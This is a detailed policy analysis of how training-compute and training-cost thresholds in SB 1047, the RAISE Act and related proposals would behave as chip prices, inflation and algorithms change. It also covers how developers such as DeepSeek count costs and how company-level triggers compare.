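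*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article published by LawAI, notes that computing has become cheaper but developers' use of it has grown faster, so training costs have risen dramatically. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs was doubling every ten months. He assumed that growth would slow as costs approached the tens of billions of dollars that private companies can afford.

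If a company keeps using the same amount of computing to train each new model, falling prices eventually bring the cost below the law's threshold. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. If prices halved every two years, a run of the same size would cost less than $100 million after about four and a half years. Grok 4 would still count as a $490 million model, because both bills used the price at the start of training.

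The effective threshold can also differ between developers in the same year. Scharre estimated that by 2027, American export controls could make training about ten times as expensive for companies limited to older chips. Suppose a restricted company pays $5 for 10^18 operations and other companies pay 50 cents. If each uses the market price of the chips it trained on, the effective threshold is 10^26 operations for the restricted company and 2 × 10^26 for the others.

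### Indexing to consumer prices

Inflation affects the formula only through the price of computing. If computing became 3 percent more expensive each year, along with everything else, a run that costs $90 million today would cost $101 million in four years, and a law with only a $100 million cost test would begin to cover it. Under a paired test, the run would also have to exceed 10^26 operations. If computing gets cheaper while rents and wages rise, the cost of the same run falls further below $100 million, even though $100 million buys less of everything else.

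SB 1047, as passed by the California Legislature, would have adjusted its $100 million figure for inflation every year from January 1, 2026, using the change in California's consumer price index for all urban consumers over the previous calendar year. With inflation of 3 percent a year, the figure would have been $103 million in 2026 and about $112.6 million in 2029. The bill rounded the figure to the nearest $100, or one part in a million, even though the calculated cost of a training run could vary several times over depending on which rental price the developer chose.

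The clause was also loosely drafted. It adjusted "the dollar amount in this subdivision", but by August the subdivision contained two amounts, $100 million for new models and $10 million for fine-tuned ones. The drafters probably meant to adjust both. The definition of a model derivative repeated the $10 million figure in a different subdivision that had no inflation clause, so the two fine-tuning figures would have diverged.

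Indexing raises the effective threshold by increasing the number of dollars in the formula, and cheaper chips raise it by increasing the number of operations each dollar buys. In the fourth year of the example, a run of 4.2 × 10^26 operations costs $105 million, so a fixed threshold covers it but an indexed threshold of $112.6 million does not.

Indexing the $100 million to consumer prices makes sense if the purpose is to spare companies below a certain size, because it keeps the figure's value steady relative to wages, rents and other expenses. But to keep the law's coverage steady, the figure would have to follow the price of computing, which in the example would lower it to $25 million after four years. The cost test would then be redundant, because every run that passed the compute test would also pass it.

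The size of the effect depends partly on how one measures price-performance. Scharre's cost projections are in 2022 dollars, which removes general inflation. If price-performance doubles every two years on that basis, the effective threshold after four years is 4 × 10^26 with indexing and about 3.6 × 10^26 without it. Under either measure, indexing at 3 percent a year raises the threshold by about 13 percent over four years, far less than cheaper computing does.

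New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, had no indexing clause, which made it slightly stricter than SB 1047 over time. Ten years of 3 percent inflation would raise an indexed $100 million threshold to $134 million but leave New York's unchanged. The difference mattered more for the definition of a large developer, because that definition used a company's cumulative spending on training frontier models. That total could only rise, and inflation would have made the fixed threshold easier to reach each year.

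New York's maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million were fixed too. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, they would have been worth about $7.4 million and $22 million in first-year dollars. SB 1047 set many of its fines as a percentage of a model's training cost, so they would have grown with training spending.

### What people forecast in 2024

Two estimates from March 2024 show how uncertain the starting point was. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips, and expected Nvidia's next generation of chips to make it considerably cheaper. Scharre projected forward from GPT-4's estimated cost and arrived at $155 million for the same run, with a range of $135 million to $170 million.

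At Clark's lower price, $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so as soon as the legislature added the cost test, it would have exempted some runs that met the compute test. At Scharre's price, $100 million would have bought only 6.5 × 10^25 operations, so the cost test would have exempted none.

The harshest critics of the June 2024 amendments used Clark's figures to argue that the cost of a 10^26 run would probably fall below $100 million before the end of that year. Scharre's projection implied that this would happen around the middle of 2025. He assumed that price-performance would double every 2.1 years, which would lower the cost to about $30 million in 2029. With his range of 1.6 to 2.9 years for the doubling time, the cost would fall below $100 million between early and late 2025.

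These forecasts are about the cost of performing a fixed number of operations. *Certified Safe (2024)*, which proposes that a federal agency approve large AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft, cites Scharre for a much steeper fall, from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. That projection is for training a model as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, which would take far fewer operations as algorithms improve. Scharre projects that the 10^26 run itself will cost about $41 million in 2028. A reader who mistook the $1 million figure for the cost of that run would expect SB 1047's cost test to exempt nearly everyone by 2028.

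### What has happened to rental prices

The prediction that a 10^26 run would cost less than $100 million by the end of 2024 was roughly right, but only for runs that used their chips efficiently. At Sarı's median October 2024 price for the group of chips that includes the H100, a 10^26 run would have cost $94 million at 40 percent utilisation and $125 million at 30 percent.

Since then, H100 rental prices have risen. The table shows what $100 million would buy at 40 percent utilisation.

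| Date | Price per H100-hour | Kind of price | Operations for $100 million | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $1.35 | Median posted price, from Sarı | 1.07 × 10^26 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract, from SemiAnalysis | 8.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract, from SemiAnalysis | 6.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| August 2026 | About $3 | Silicon Data's figures | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

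These prices come from different parts of the market, so the table makes the rise look smoother than it was and may exaggerate its size. But prices have risen within each source. SemiAnalysis's contract price, for example, rose 38 percent in five months.

Scharre projected that a 10^26-operation training run would cost about $68 million in 2022 dollars by mid-2026. At the August price for H100s, it would cost $208 million. Adjusting for inflation would close only a small part of the gap.

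But the H100 is an old chip by 2026, and much of the long-term improvement in price-performance comes from moving to newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has roughly 2.25 times the H100's peak speed, so at the same utilisation a 10^26 run would take about 31 million B200-hours instead of 69 million H100-hours. Tunguz recorded a B200 price of $2.31 an hour in early March 2026, which would have put the cost of the run at $71 million, close to Scharre's projection. The price was $4.95 six weeks later, which would have put it at $153 million, almost exactly Scharre's estimate for 2024.

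For a developer renting B200s, the effective threshold therefore fell from 1.4 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations in six weeks. It could fall no further, because a law that pairs a cost test with a compute test doesn't cover runs below 10^26 operations, however expensive a chip shortage makes them. A law with only a cost test has no such limit, so at $3 per H100-hour it would cover a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, half the size that either state's compute test required.

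For a developer using H100s, SB 1047's cost test would have exempted almost no models in the two years after 2024, when the usual prediction was that it would exempt more and more. Requiring a model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds therefore mattered less in that period than either side expected. The 2026 prices don't disprove the long-term trend in price-performance, because rental prices depend on demand for chips as well as their quality, and a shortage can end.

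### When the same capability gets cheaper

Better algorithms mean that a model trained with a given number of operations can be more capable, but they don't change the effective threshold in operations. Scharre estimated that algorithmic efficiency for language models was doubling every 8.4 months, halving the compute needed to reach the same performance. Over four years, that is roughly a fiftyfold improvement, compared with less than fourfold from hardware. Together, these improvements reduce the cost of matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations from $155 million to less than $1 million.

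The algorithmic estimate is much less certain than the hardware one. Scharre's range for the doubling time is 5.3 to 13 months, which implies a 13-fold to 530-fold improvement over four years. He also warned that progress could slow for everyone else if the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. The forecast is also hard to check, because in 2024 there was no model known to have used 10^26 operations that later ones could be compared with.

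Higher rental prices would delay the fall in the cost of reaching a given capability but not prevent it. If a 10^26 run still cost $208 million in 2028, a fiftyfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would let a developer reach the same performance for about $4 million. That is several times what Scharre projected, but still far below $100 million.

The three versions of SB 1047's definition would have responded to this very differently. Suppose algorithms improve fiftyfold in four years and hardware prices follow the example in the first table. One can then describe the most capable exempt model by the number of operations it would have taken to train in the first year:

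- Under the March 2024 text, which covered models with similar performance to a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, the most capable exempt model would still be equivalent to about 10^26.
- Under a compute test alone, it would be equivalent to 5 × 10^27.
- Under the paired test as passed, it would be equivalent to 2 × 10^28 before any indexing, about 400 times the largest run with a published estimate when California debated the bill.

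Most of the increase under the paired test comes from algorithms, and a compute threshold alone would also have allowed that part. The cost test multiplies it by four.

Whether a law should keep covering a model that has become cheap to train depends partly on how dangerous the model is and partly on how many developers a regulator can supervise. Scharre thought that wider access to models at the 2024 threshold would not necessarily be a problem. If they proved harmless, or if society learned to protect itself against them, a law could reasonably stop covering them. If they proved to help people build biological weapons, they would be just as dangerous at a training cost of $1 million as at $155 million, and many more people could train one. In that case, he wrote, the compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms improved.

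Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because a model of a given capability may become less risky over time if defenders benefit from AI more than attackers do, or if institutions get better at handling accidents and attacks. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, does not change the risk from a model trained with 10^26 operations, so a regulator that raises the threshold to exempt smaller developers accepts more risk. Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's AI Act reflects a misunderstanding of this point, since it lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to update its threshold without explaining why.

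*Certified Safe* argues that the pressure on a regulator to raise its threshold would become very strong, because with a fixed threshold the agency would end up regulating "any actor with even a few chips at its disposal". This warning confuses the cost of a capability with the cost of 10^26 operations. Ten H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need almost 800 years to perform that many operations. The warning would apply only if the agency lowered its threshold as algorithms improved, to about 2 × 10^24 operations by 2028 and further after that. In that case, the paper's proposal for a series of thresholds is sensible, with only a duty to report at the lowest and full approval at the highest.

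Heim and Koessler also describe thresholds that move automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. SB 1047's cost test was a sort of automatic threshold, but it moved with the chip market, which reflects neither the size of the largest runs nor the danger of the models. In the four-year example, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would reach 1.3 × 10^27 operations, about three times as high as the $100 million threshold. In a chip shortage, the $100 million threshold could fall back to 10^26 operations even while the largest runs kept growing.

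There is also a case for leaving a compute threshold at 10^26 operations after the leading models far exceed it. Scharre expected the largest runs to reach 10^28 operations by the late 2020s. At the rate of algorithmic progress he assumed, it would take almost five more years before anyone could match those models with only 10^26. Until then, a law with a fixed compute threshold would cover everyone who reproduced them, including companies that did it fairly cheaply. He thought the threshold would affect few developers, because a run of 10^26 operations would probably still cost tens of millions of dollars.

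A $100 million floor would exempt those runs. If $100 million bought 4 × 10^26 operations in 2028 and price-performance kept doubling every two years, a developer could match a 2028 model trained with 10^28 operations for less than $100 million after about two and a half years. Adding the cost test would roughly halve how long the law covered everyone able to build such a model.

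## How training cost can be undercounted, and who could check it

In December 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a language model that scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, less than 6 percent of the bill's $100 million threshold.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how DeepSeek calculated this figure. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, then multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2. It left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train matching models with and without a feature to measure its effect. Six months later, New York's legislature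 wrote almost the same calculation into the RAISE Act, which counted only the rental value of the final run.

The commentary *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) put DeepSeek-V3's cost at a fiftieth of that of comparable models, which implies that they cost about $280 million each. The gap is smaller when calculated from chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on better chips. At $2 an hour, that training would cost $62 million, or 11 times V3's cost.

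An elevenfold saving is still large, and it is real. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so by the usual rule its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in both bills. V3 changed the argument about thresholds because it performed nearly as well as the best models on the market while falling far below both the compute and cost thresholds.

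Counting more of DeepSeek's work would not have put V3 over $100 million. Two of the ablation experiments DeepSeek describes involved eight models, the largest with 229 billion parameters. By the same rule, training all eight took about 11 percent as many operations as V3's pre-training, which would cost roughly $580,000. DeepSeek surely ran many other experiments, but even if V3's final run made up only 9.6 percent of its research compute, the share Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's final runs, the total would be $58 million.

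### The teacher model

Casper and colleagues also noted that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of training a "teacher" model from which V3 partly learned. DeepSeek's papers support this, although the omitted amount seems to have been small. V3's fine-tuning examples for mathematics, coding and logic came from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", an early version of the company's reasoning model, and V3's cost table has no entry for training that model.

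*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 started from V3, even though V3 was itself trained on an R1 model's answers. Both are possible because V3-Base, the pre-trained model, came before V3, the finished one. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base and trained an internal R1, presumably from that base. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the internal model's answers to produce V3. The R1 released in January 2025 also started from V3-Base and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data.

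In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour. If the internal teacher cost about the same, including it would raise V3's cost by about 5 percent. The increase could be larger or smaller, since the internal teacher was not necessarily the R1 model DeepSeek released, and the R1 total excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek also used an older model, V2.5, to write answers for training V3 on tasks such as creative writing, and V3's total excludes V2.5's training cost.

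R1's own cost depends even more on where one starts counting. The last stage took 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000. Most of the rest of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental model whose answers DeepSeek used as training examples for R1. Adding the cost of V3-Base brings the total to about $5.9 million. The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest, though all three use the same records and the same price per chip-hour.

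### Costs that the bills' definitions miss

The $82,000 figure comes closest to a literal reading of the RAISE Act's "final training run". SB 1047 counted the computing power used to train the model, which more naturally includes the computing power used for V3-Base, since R1's parameters began as V3-Base's.

Neither bill counted abandoned runs, but some cases are hard to classify. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fine-tuning an openly documented language model at four learning rates (settings that control how far each step moves the parameters). The four runs took place at the same time, each using 256 chips for 36 hours. If the developers kept only one result, the other three runs used about 27,600 chip-hours, worth $55,000 of the estimated $2.75 million total. A developer could argue that those three were never part of the final run. The same problem arises when a run goes wrong and the developer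 returns to an earlier saved copy, discarding days of computing. DeepSeek reported that this never happened with V3.

Neither bill mentioned synthetic data, which leaves another gap. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also spend heavily on generating data, training reward models and teaching models to reason, and current rules often leave this work out. Developers can count it, as DeepSeek did when it listed 5,000 chip-hours for creating R1's fine-tuning data. They could most easily leave out data they had generated months earlier for another project, before "the start of training".

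SB 1047 had no clause on distillation. A small model trained on a covered model's answers is neither a copy nor a fine-tuned version of it, so the bill would have covered the small model only if its own training passed both thresholds. The RAISE Act partly closed this gap with its $5 million rule, but the New York State Assembly defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters, so training one on the other's answers would not have counted as distillation, even if the other model had cost more than $100 million. The Act also regulated only companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that only distilled other companies' models, at $6 million each, would not have passed $100 million until its seventeenth model.

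A developer might also split one $180 million run between two companies. Both bills defined a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which probably covers this case if a regulator can prove the coordination. The California Legislature added that courts should disregard corporate formalities when affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability. That clause helped determine who would pay for a violation, but not whether a model was covered.

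New York's test of total spending would not have stopped a developer from spreading its costs over several models, though that seems to be its purpose. Only spending on "frontier models" counted toward the total, and a model that wasn't distilled from another had to cost more than $100 million to qualify as one. If a company had trained three separate models at $90 million each, none of that spending would have counted.

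Building on an open model is harder to prevent, because the two developers need not coordinate. Suppose a startup downloads Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and trains it with another 7 × 10^25. At the earlier assumptions of $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, the startup's share costs $97 million and the total is $150 million. The startup's training used more than twice the operations in SB 1047's fine-tuning rule and cost nearly ten times its dollar floor, but the rule applied only when the original was itself a covered model, and Llama 3.1-405B was not. The bill would have covered the result only if a court added Meta's training to the startup's. The June RAISE Act had no fine-tuning rule, so the same question would have arisen in New York. The European Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by counting the compute used to produce any parameters a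 developer starts from.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe related ways to save training compute. A developer can use an existing model to guide a new one through its early training, or enlarge a trained model instead of starting again. They estimate that reusing models can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, and that enlarging one saves 20 to 76 percent. A developer can also train a model less and use more compute for each answer. Within limits, a hundred to a thousand times more compute per answer can replace about 99 percent of training compute. Neither bill counted compute used after release, so this shift would have lowered a model's official cost.

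The remaining gap is the choice of price, since the developer decided which market prices to average.

### Broad and narrow accounting rules

Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles for cost and compute accounting. They favored counting broadly because they wanted rules that were harder to game, did not discourage spending on safety and worked the same way across companies and countries.

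They would also give cost and compute separate triggers, so that exceeding either would bring a model under the law. A developer then could not avoid coverage by switching between data written by paid experts and data generated by a model. This works best when "cost" includes payments for data. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act calculated cost from computing alone, so a developer that left a month of training out of its chip-hours would lower both figures at once. Separate triggers would still have stopped a developer from avoiding coverage through a low computing price, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be covered whatever its cost.

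If a law excludes safety spending from the total to avoid discouraging safety work, it has to separate that spending from the cost of ordinary training. This is difficult because some fine-tuning teaches a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow harmless ones more accurately. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to classify all of that fine-tuning as safety work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends narrower counting. The forum is an association of large AI companies. Casper and colleagues describe it as representing industry interests, and they knew of no other openly available guidelines when they wrote. The forum has reasons beyond its members' interests. It treats training compute as a proxy for a model's capability until better measures mature, and it wants developers to apply thresholds consistently and objectively.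 On that view, a failed experiment doesn't belong in the total, because it contributes to the released model's capability only through what researchers learned from it.

The narrow approach makes more sense for a compute threshold than for a cost threshold, because work that never reached the model is irrelevant to how capable the model is. When a legislature wants to know whether a company can afford an audit, $200 million spent on failed runs is as relevant as $200 million spent on a successful one. SB 1047's supporters presented the dollar floor mainly as protection for startups, a purpose that would have justified broader counting than the bill used.

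Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting the compute count for the techniques they describe. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, and allow for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model. A reused model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then count as 2 × 10^26. They acknowledge that their evidence for these savings comes from experiments not designed to measure them. Applying the same adjustment to dollars would be awkward, because a model that cost $15 million to train would count as costing $150 million, a figure based on neither actual spending nor market prices.

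### What the evidence can show

Much of the same evidence bears on both an operation count and a dollar figure, but it doesn't establish both equally well.

| Evidence | What it shows about operations | What it shows about dollar value |
|---|---|---|
| Published design and amount of training data | A good estimate, if the developer reported both truthfully | Little without the chip type, utilisation and price |
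| Cloud company's usage records | An upper limit, because the company may not know utilisation | Exact chip-hours, but not which market price to use |
| Developer's training logs | A direct count of the work the law includes | Exact chip-hours, with the same problem of price |
| Developer's invoices | Very little | What the developer paid, which neither bill used |

V3 provides a test of the first kind of evidence. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's published design that training took 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly a tenth fewer hours than DeepSeek reported. But it puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a price equivalent to $1.16 per chip-hour instead of $2. The estimate also doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported everything truthfully, because although anyone can download V3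 and count its parameters, only DeepSeek knows how much text it used.

Cloud records are more useful for checking a dollar threshold than a compute threshold, because calculating cost from chip-hours doesn't require knowing utilisation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a cloud company estimates how much compute each customer has used. A customer's total use is an upper limit on any single run there, so the estimate can show that a run was below a threshold without revealing what the customer was doing. Suppose a customer rents 40 million H100-hours. At full speed, these chips could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the records alone can't rule out a run above 10^26. At $2 an hour, the whole rental is worth $80 million, which rules out a run above $100 million. At $3, it is worth $120 million, and the records can't rule one out. The records also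 exclude any chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

### Who had to check

Under SB 1047, a developer that concluded its model fell below the threshold had nothing to file, so other people would have had to discover any mistake. The bill gave them several ways to do so, but each had a gap.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check customers using enough computing to train a covered model, and to record how those customers paid. Operators had to keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. But the bill defined a cluster as machines that could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used in the earlier examples. The example run that cost $139 million needed only 30,000. The bill didn't specify a number format, and chips run faster with shorter numbers,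 so counting those faster speeds would bring more clusters under the rule. The fines were also small, at most $50,000 for a first violation, even if the operator had earned $139 million from the customer it failed to check.

Auditors would have been well placed to correct a cost estimate because they would have had access to a developer's unredacted records, which could include training logs and invoices. But only developers of covered models would have had to hire an auditor, so a developer that wrongly placed its model below the threshold would never have had an audit.

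Employees could have helped check a company's cost figure, since engineers and finance staff know roughly how many chips a training run used and for how long. SB 1047 would have protected employees of covered developers, and of their contractors, who reported violations to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. But if a company claimed to be below the threshold, its employees would first have had to show that the model was covered. The bill partly avoided this problem by leaving California's general whistleblower law in place. Even so, an engineer who knows the chip-hours might not know whether the market price the company chose was reasonable.

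The attorney general could sue under either bill and demand the logs and invoices that outsiders never see, but it would have been difficult to know whom to sue. New York's June text had no provisions for auditors, customer checks or whistleblowers. It prohibited false statements only by large developers and only about documents the Act required. A company that used a false cost estimate to conclude that it wasn't a large developer would not have violated that prohibition, although it would have violated the Act's other duties if the true cost was above the threshold.

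### How serious is the problem?

Neither state's cost threshold ever took effect, so no developer has had a chance to evade one. The documented cases concern reporting and distillation. DeepSeek's published training cost excluded research and a teacher model, though the same paragraph disclosed the research exclusion. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted answers from Claude, which shows that companies do train on the output of competitors' models, but not that they do so to avoid regulation. Splitting a training run between companies or building on an open model to stay under a legal threshold remains hypothetical.

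The gaps would probably make no difference for the largest runs. Suppose a developer excludes 15 percent of its chip-hours by classifying them as data generation, and prices the rest at $1.40 an hour instead of $2. Together these choices reduce the official cost by about 40 percent. A $160 million run then counts as $95 million and falls below the $100 million threshold, but a run that cost $490 million, as Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, still counts as about $292 million. Only runs that cost between $100 million and $168 million could fall below the threshold this way.

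Few models with public cost estimates fall within that range. Claude Opus 4 might, as might GPT-4.5 if its cost was at the lowest end of its estimates. The companies most likely to have models there are those catching up with the leaders, and they would have had the most to gain from a low figure. Under SB 1047, a low enough figure would have spared them a yearly audit and a written safety protocol, and they might have been able to reach it just by choosing a defensible price.

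A reporting duty that began below the threshold would have made undercounting much harder. If California had required developers to report their planned chip-hours for any run costing more than, say, $50 million, the attorney general could have compared the reports with cloud records and asked why a developer had chosen an unusually low price. Developers could still have disagreed about which work to count, but they would have had to make their case to a regulator.

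## Does a dollar figure measure danger or the means to comply?

Which work should count toward training cost depends partly on the threshold's purpose, and supporters of dollar thresholds have had two in mind. One is to identify dangerous models, since models that cost more to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The other is to exempt companies that can't afford to comply. A developer that can spend $100 million on computing can presumably also pay for a safety plan and an auditor.

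People often give both reasons together. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, reproduces a letter in which Anthropic approved of exempting smaller companies because they probably won't build powerful models and the law shouldn't burden them needlessly. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, makes a similar pair of arguments for compute thresholds. It says that training compute closely tracks capability among models of one type, and that the largest runs cost so much that a threshold at that level automatically exempts small developers.

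As long as progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, the companies that could build dangerous models were also the ones that could afford to comply. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that these runs needed scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see who was attempting them and roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be. A threshold's two purposes, covering dangerous models and exempting companies that can't afford to comply, conflict when a small company can build a dangerous model.

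### Why the two purposes need different lines

Suppose that a model able to help with a serious cyberattack costs $100 million to train this year, and that a company needs a training budget of about $100 million to comfortably afford to comply with the law. A $100 million threshold then covers the dangerous models and spares small companies. If better algorithms and chips cut the cost of the same capability to $10 million, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to $10 million to keep covering every such model, but leave it at $100 million, or raise it slightly for inflation, to keep sparing small companies. A developer that spends $30 million on a run could then train a dangerous model but could not comfortably afford to comply, so the legislature can't use a dollar figure alone to decide whether to cover it.

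The right threshold for sparing small companies also depends on what the law requires of them. A company with ten employees can fill in a two-page form but may not be able to pay for a yearly audit. The danger of its model is the same whichever of these the law requires.

Past spending on training is also a poor measure of how much money a company has left. A startup might spend $150 million of its remaining $151 million on a model and then fail to find customers. The model is as capable as it would be if a richer company owned it, but the startup can't pay an auditor for long. A retailer with billions in profit could easily pay for audits of a $20 million model, though the auditors might find little to worry about.

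Arnold and colleagues recommend separate tools for addressing risk and the burden of compliance. They observe that debates often get stuck on whether a threshold burdens a particular group, even though moving the threshold is often a poor way to help that group. A legislature could instead set the threshold by risk and then exempt small businesses or give them only some of the duties, such as reporting without the full set of tests.

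### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after working on the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

They accept that laws have to use proxies, but they think training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Part of its ability came from the computing it did for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

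Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the counting rules to get harder too. A developer might use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a new model with that design for less than the threshold. The law would have to specify whether the new model is covered because a covered model helped create it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but doubt that states would agree on the answers.

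Some of the risks they describe don't come from any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. It might also combine a highly capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows about them.

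Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring for new kinds of attack. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial institutions as companies, with rules that vary by size. A manufacturer usually can't make a drug riskier after it has left the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time.

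Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This counts much more than SB 1047's training cost, because it includes salaries, data, experiments and failed runs. OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024, would have exceeded it. MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in a year, would have reached it only if their other research costs were several times their compute spending.

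A dollar trigger serves both purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a high enough figure would avoid burdening startups and direct scarce regulatory staff to the five to ten American companies where the newest risks are likely to appear. It would also make some duties easier to write. A covered company could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, so the law would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

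They also mention a compromise, in which a developer takes on company-wide duties once it has trained one model with 10^26 operations or at a cost of $100 million. This would keep the familiar thresholds and their counting problems, but extend the duties to security and staffing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-level trigger to need fewer updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. The dollar amounts may still need updating. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. A year later, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.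 The new revenue cutoff was five times the earlier one, although it counted only revenue from AI.

### What the California working group recommended

Trade groups that wanted changes to SB 53 cited the governor's working group to argue against company-level tests. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, does caution against "generic" company-level tests, but its advice depends on what a law is for.

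A threshold can be based on the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to build the model, whether money, compute or data; the model's test results, such as whether it can find software vulnerabilities; or the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it. Legislators should first match the threshold to their purpose. A law meant to protect startups could use headcount or revenue, one meant to prevent misuse could use test results, and one concerned with large-scale disruption could use the number of users. None of these laws would need a threshold based on the resources used to build the model.

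The working group advises legislators not to use cost thresholds alone. It calls training compute a reasonable first filter and says dollar costs are harder to compare between developers. It notes that compute is a limited predictor of risk, partly because it does not measure how widely people use a model.

The working group gives DeepSeek as an example of a developer that company-level tests could miss. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI looks large. These criticisms apply to measures that ignore the particular features of the AI business. Spending on AI research, which is also a company-level measure, would exclude the company that is only experimenting. It would probably still miss DeepSeek, whose published training costs are far below $1 billion.

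The working group also recommended considering when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue does fairly well on the first two, because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts this year's training run and accountants have established ways of calculating it. A private company's revenue is hard for outsiders to check, but so is its training cost.

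### Four developers compared

Four hypothetical developers show how much the choice of test matters. Their training costs assume the earlier figures of $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, at which 10^26 operations cost $139 million.

- The established leader has $40 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its largest run used 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $417 million.
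- The young laboratory has raised $4 billion from investors but has only $40 million in revenue. It spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, and its largest run used 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $278 million.
- The retailer has $20 billion in revenue, almost none of it from AI, and spends $150 million a year on AI research. Its largest run used 2 × 10^25 operations and cost $28 million.
- The foreign laboratory publishes no accounts. It does report that its model has 500 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and that it trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

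| Test | Established leader | Young laboratory | Retailer | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute over 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Training cost over $100 million | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Probably covered |
| Revenue over $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Unknown |
| Compute and training cost (SB 1047) | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Probably covered |
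| Compute and revenue (SB 53's large developers) | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Unknown |
| AI research spending over $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Unknown |
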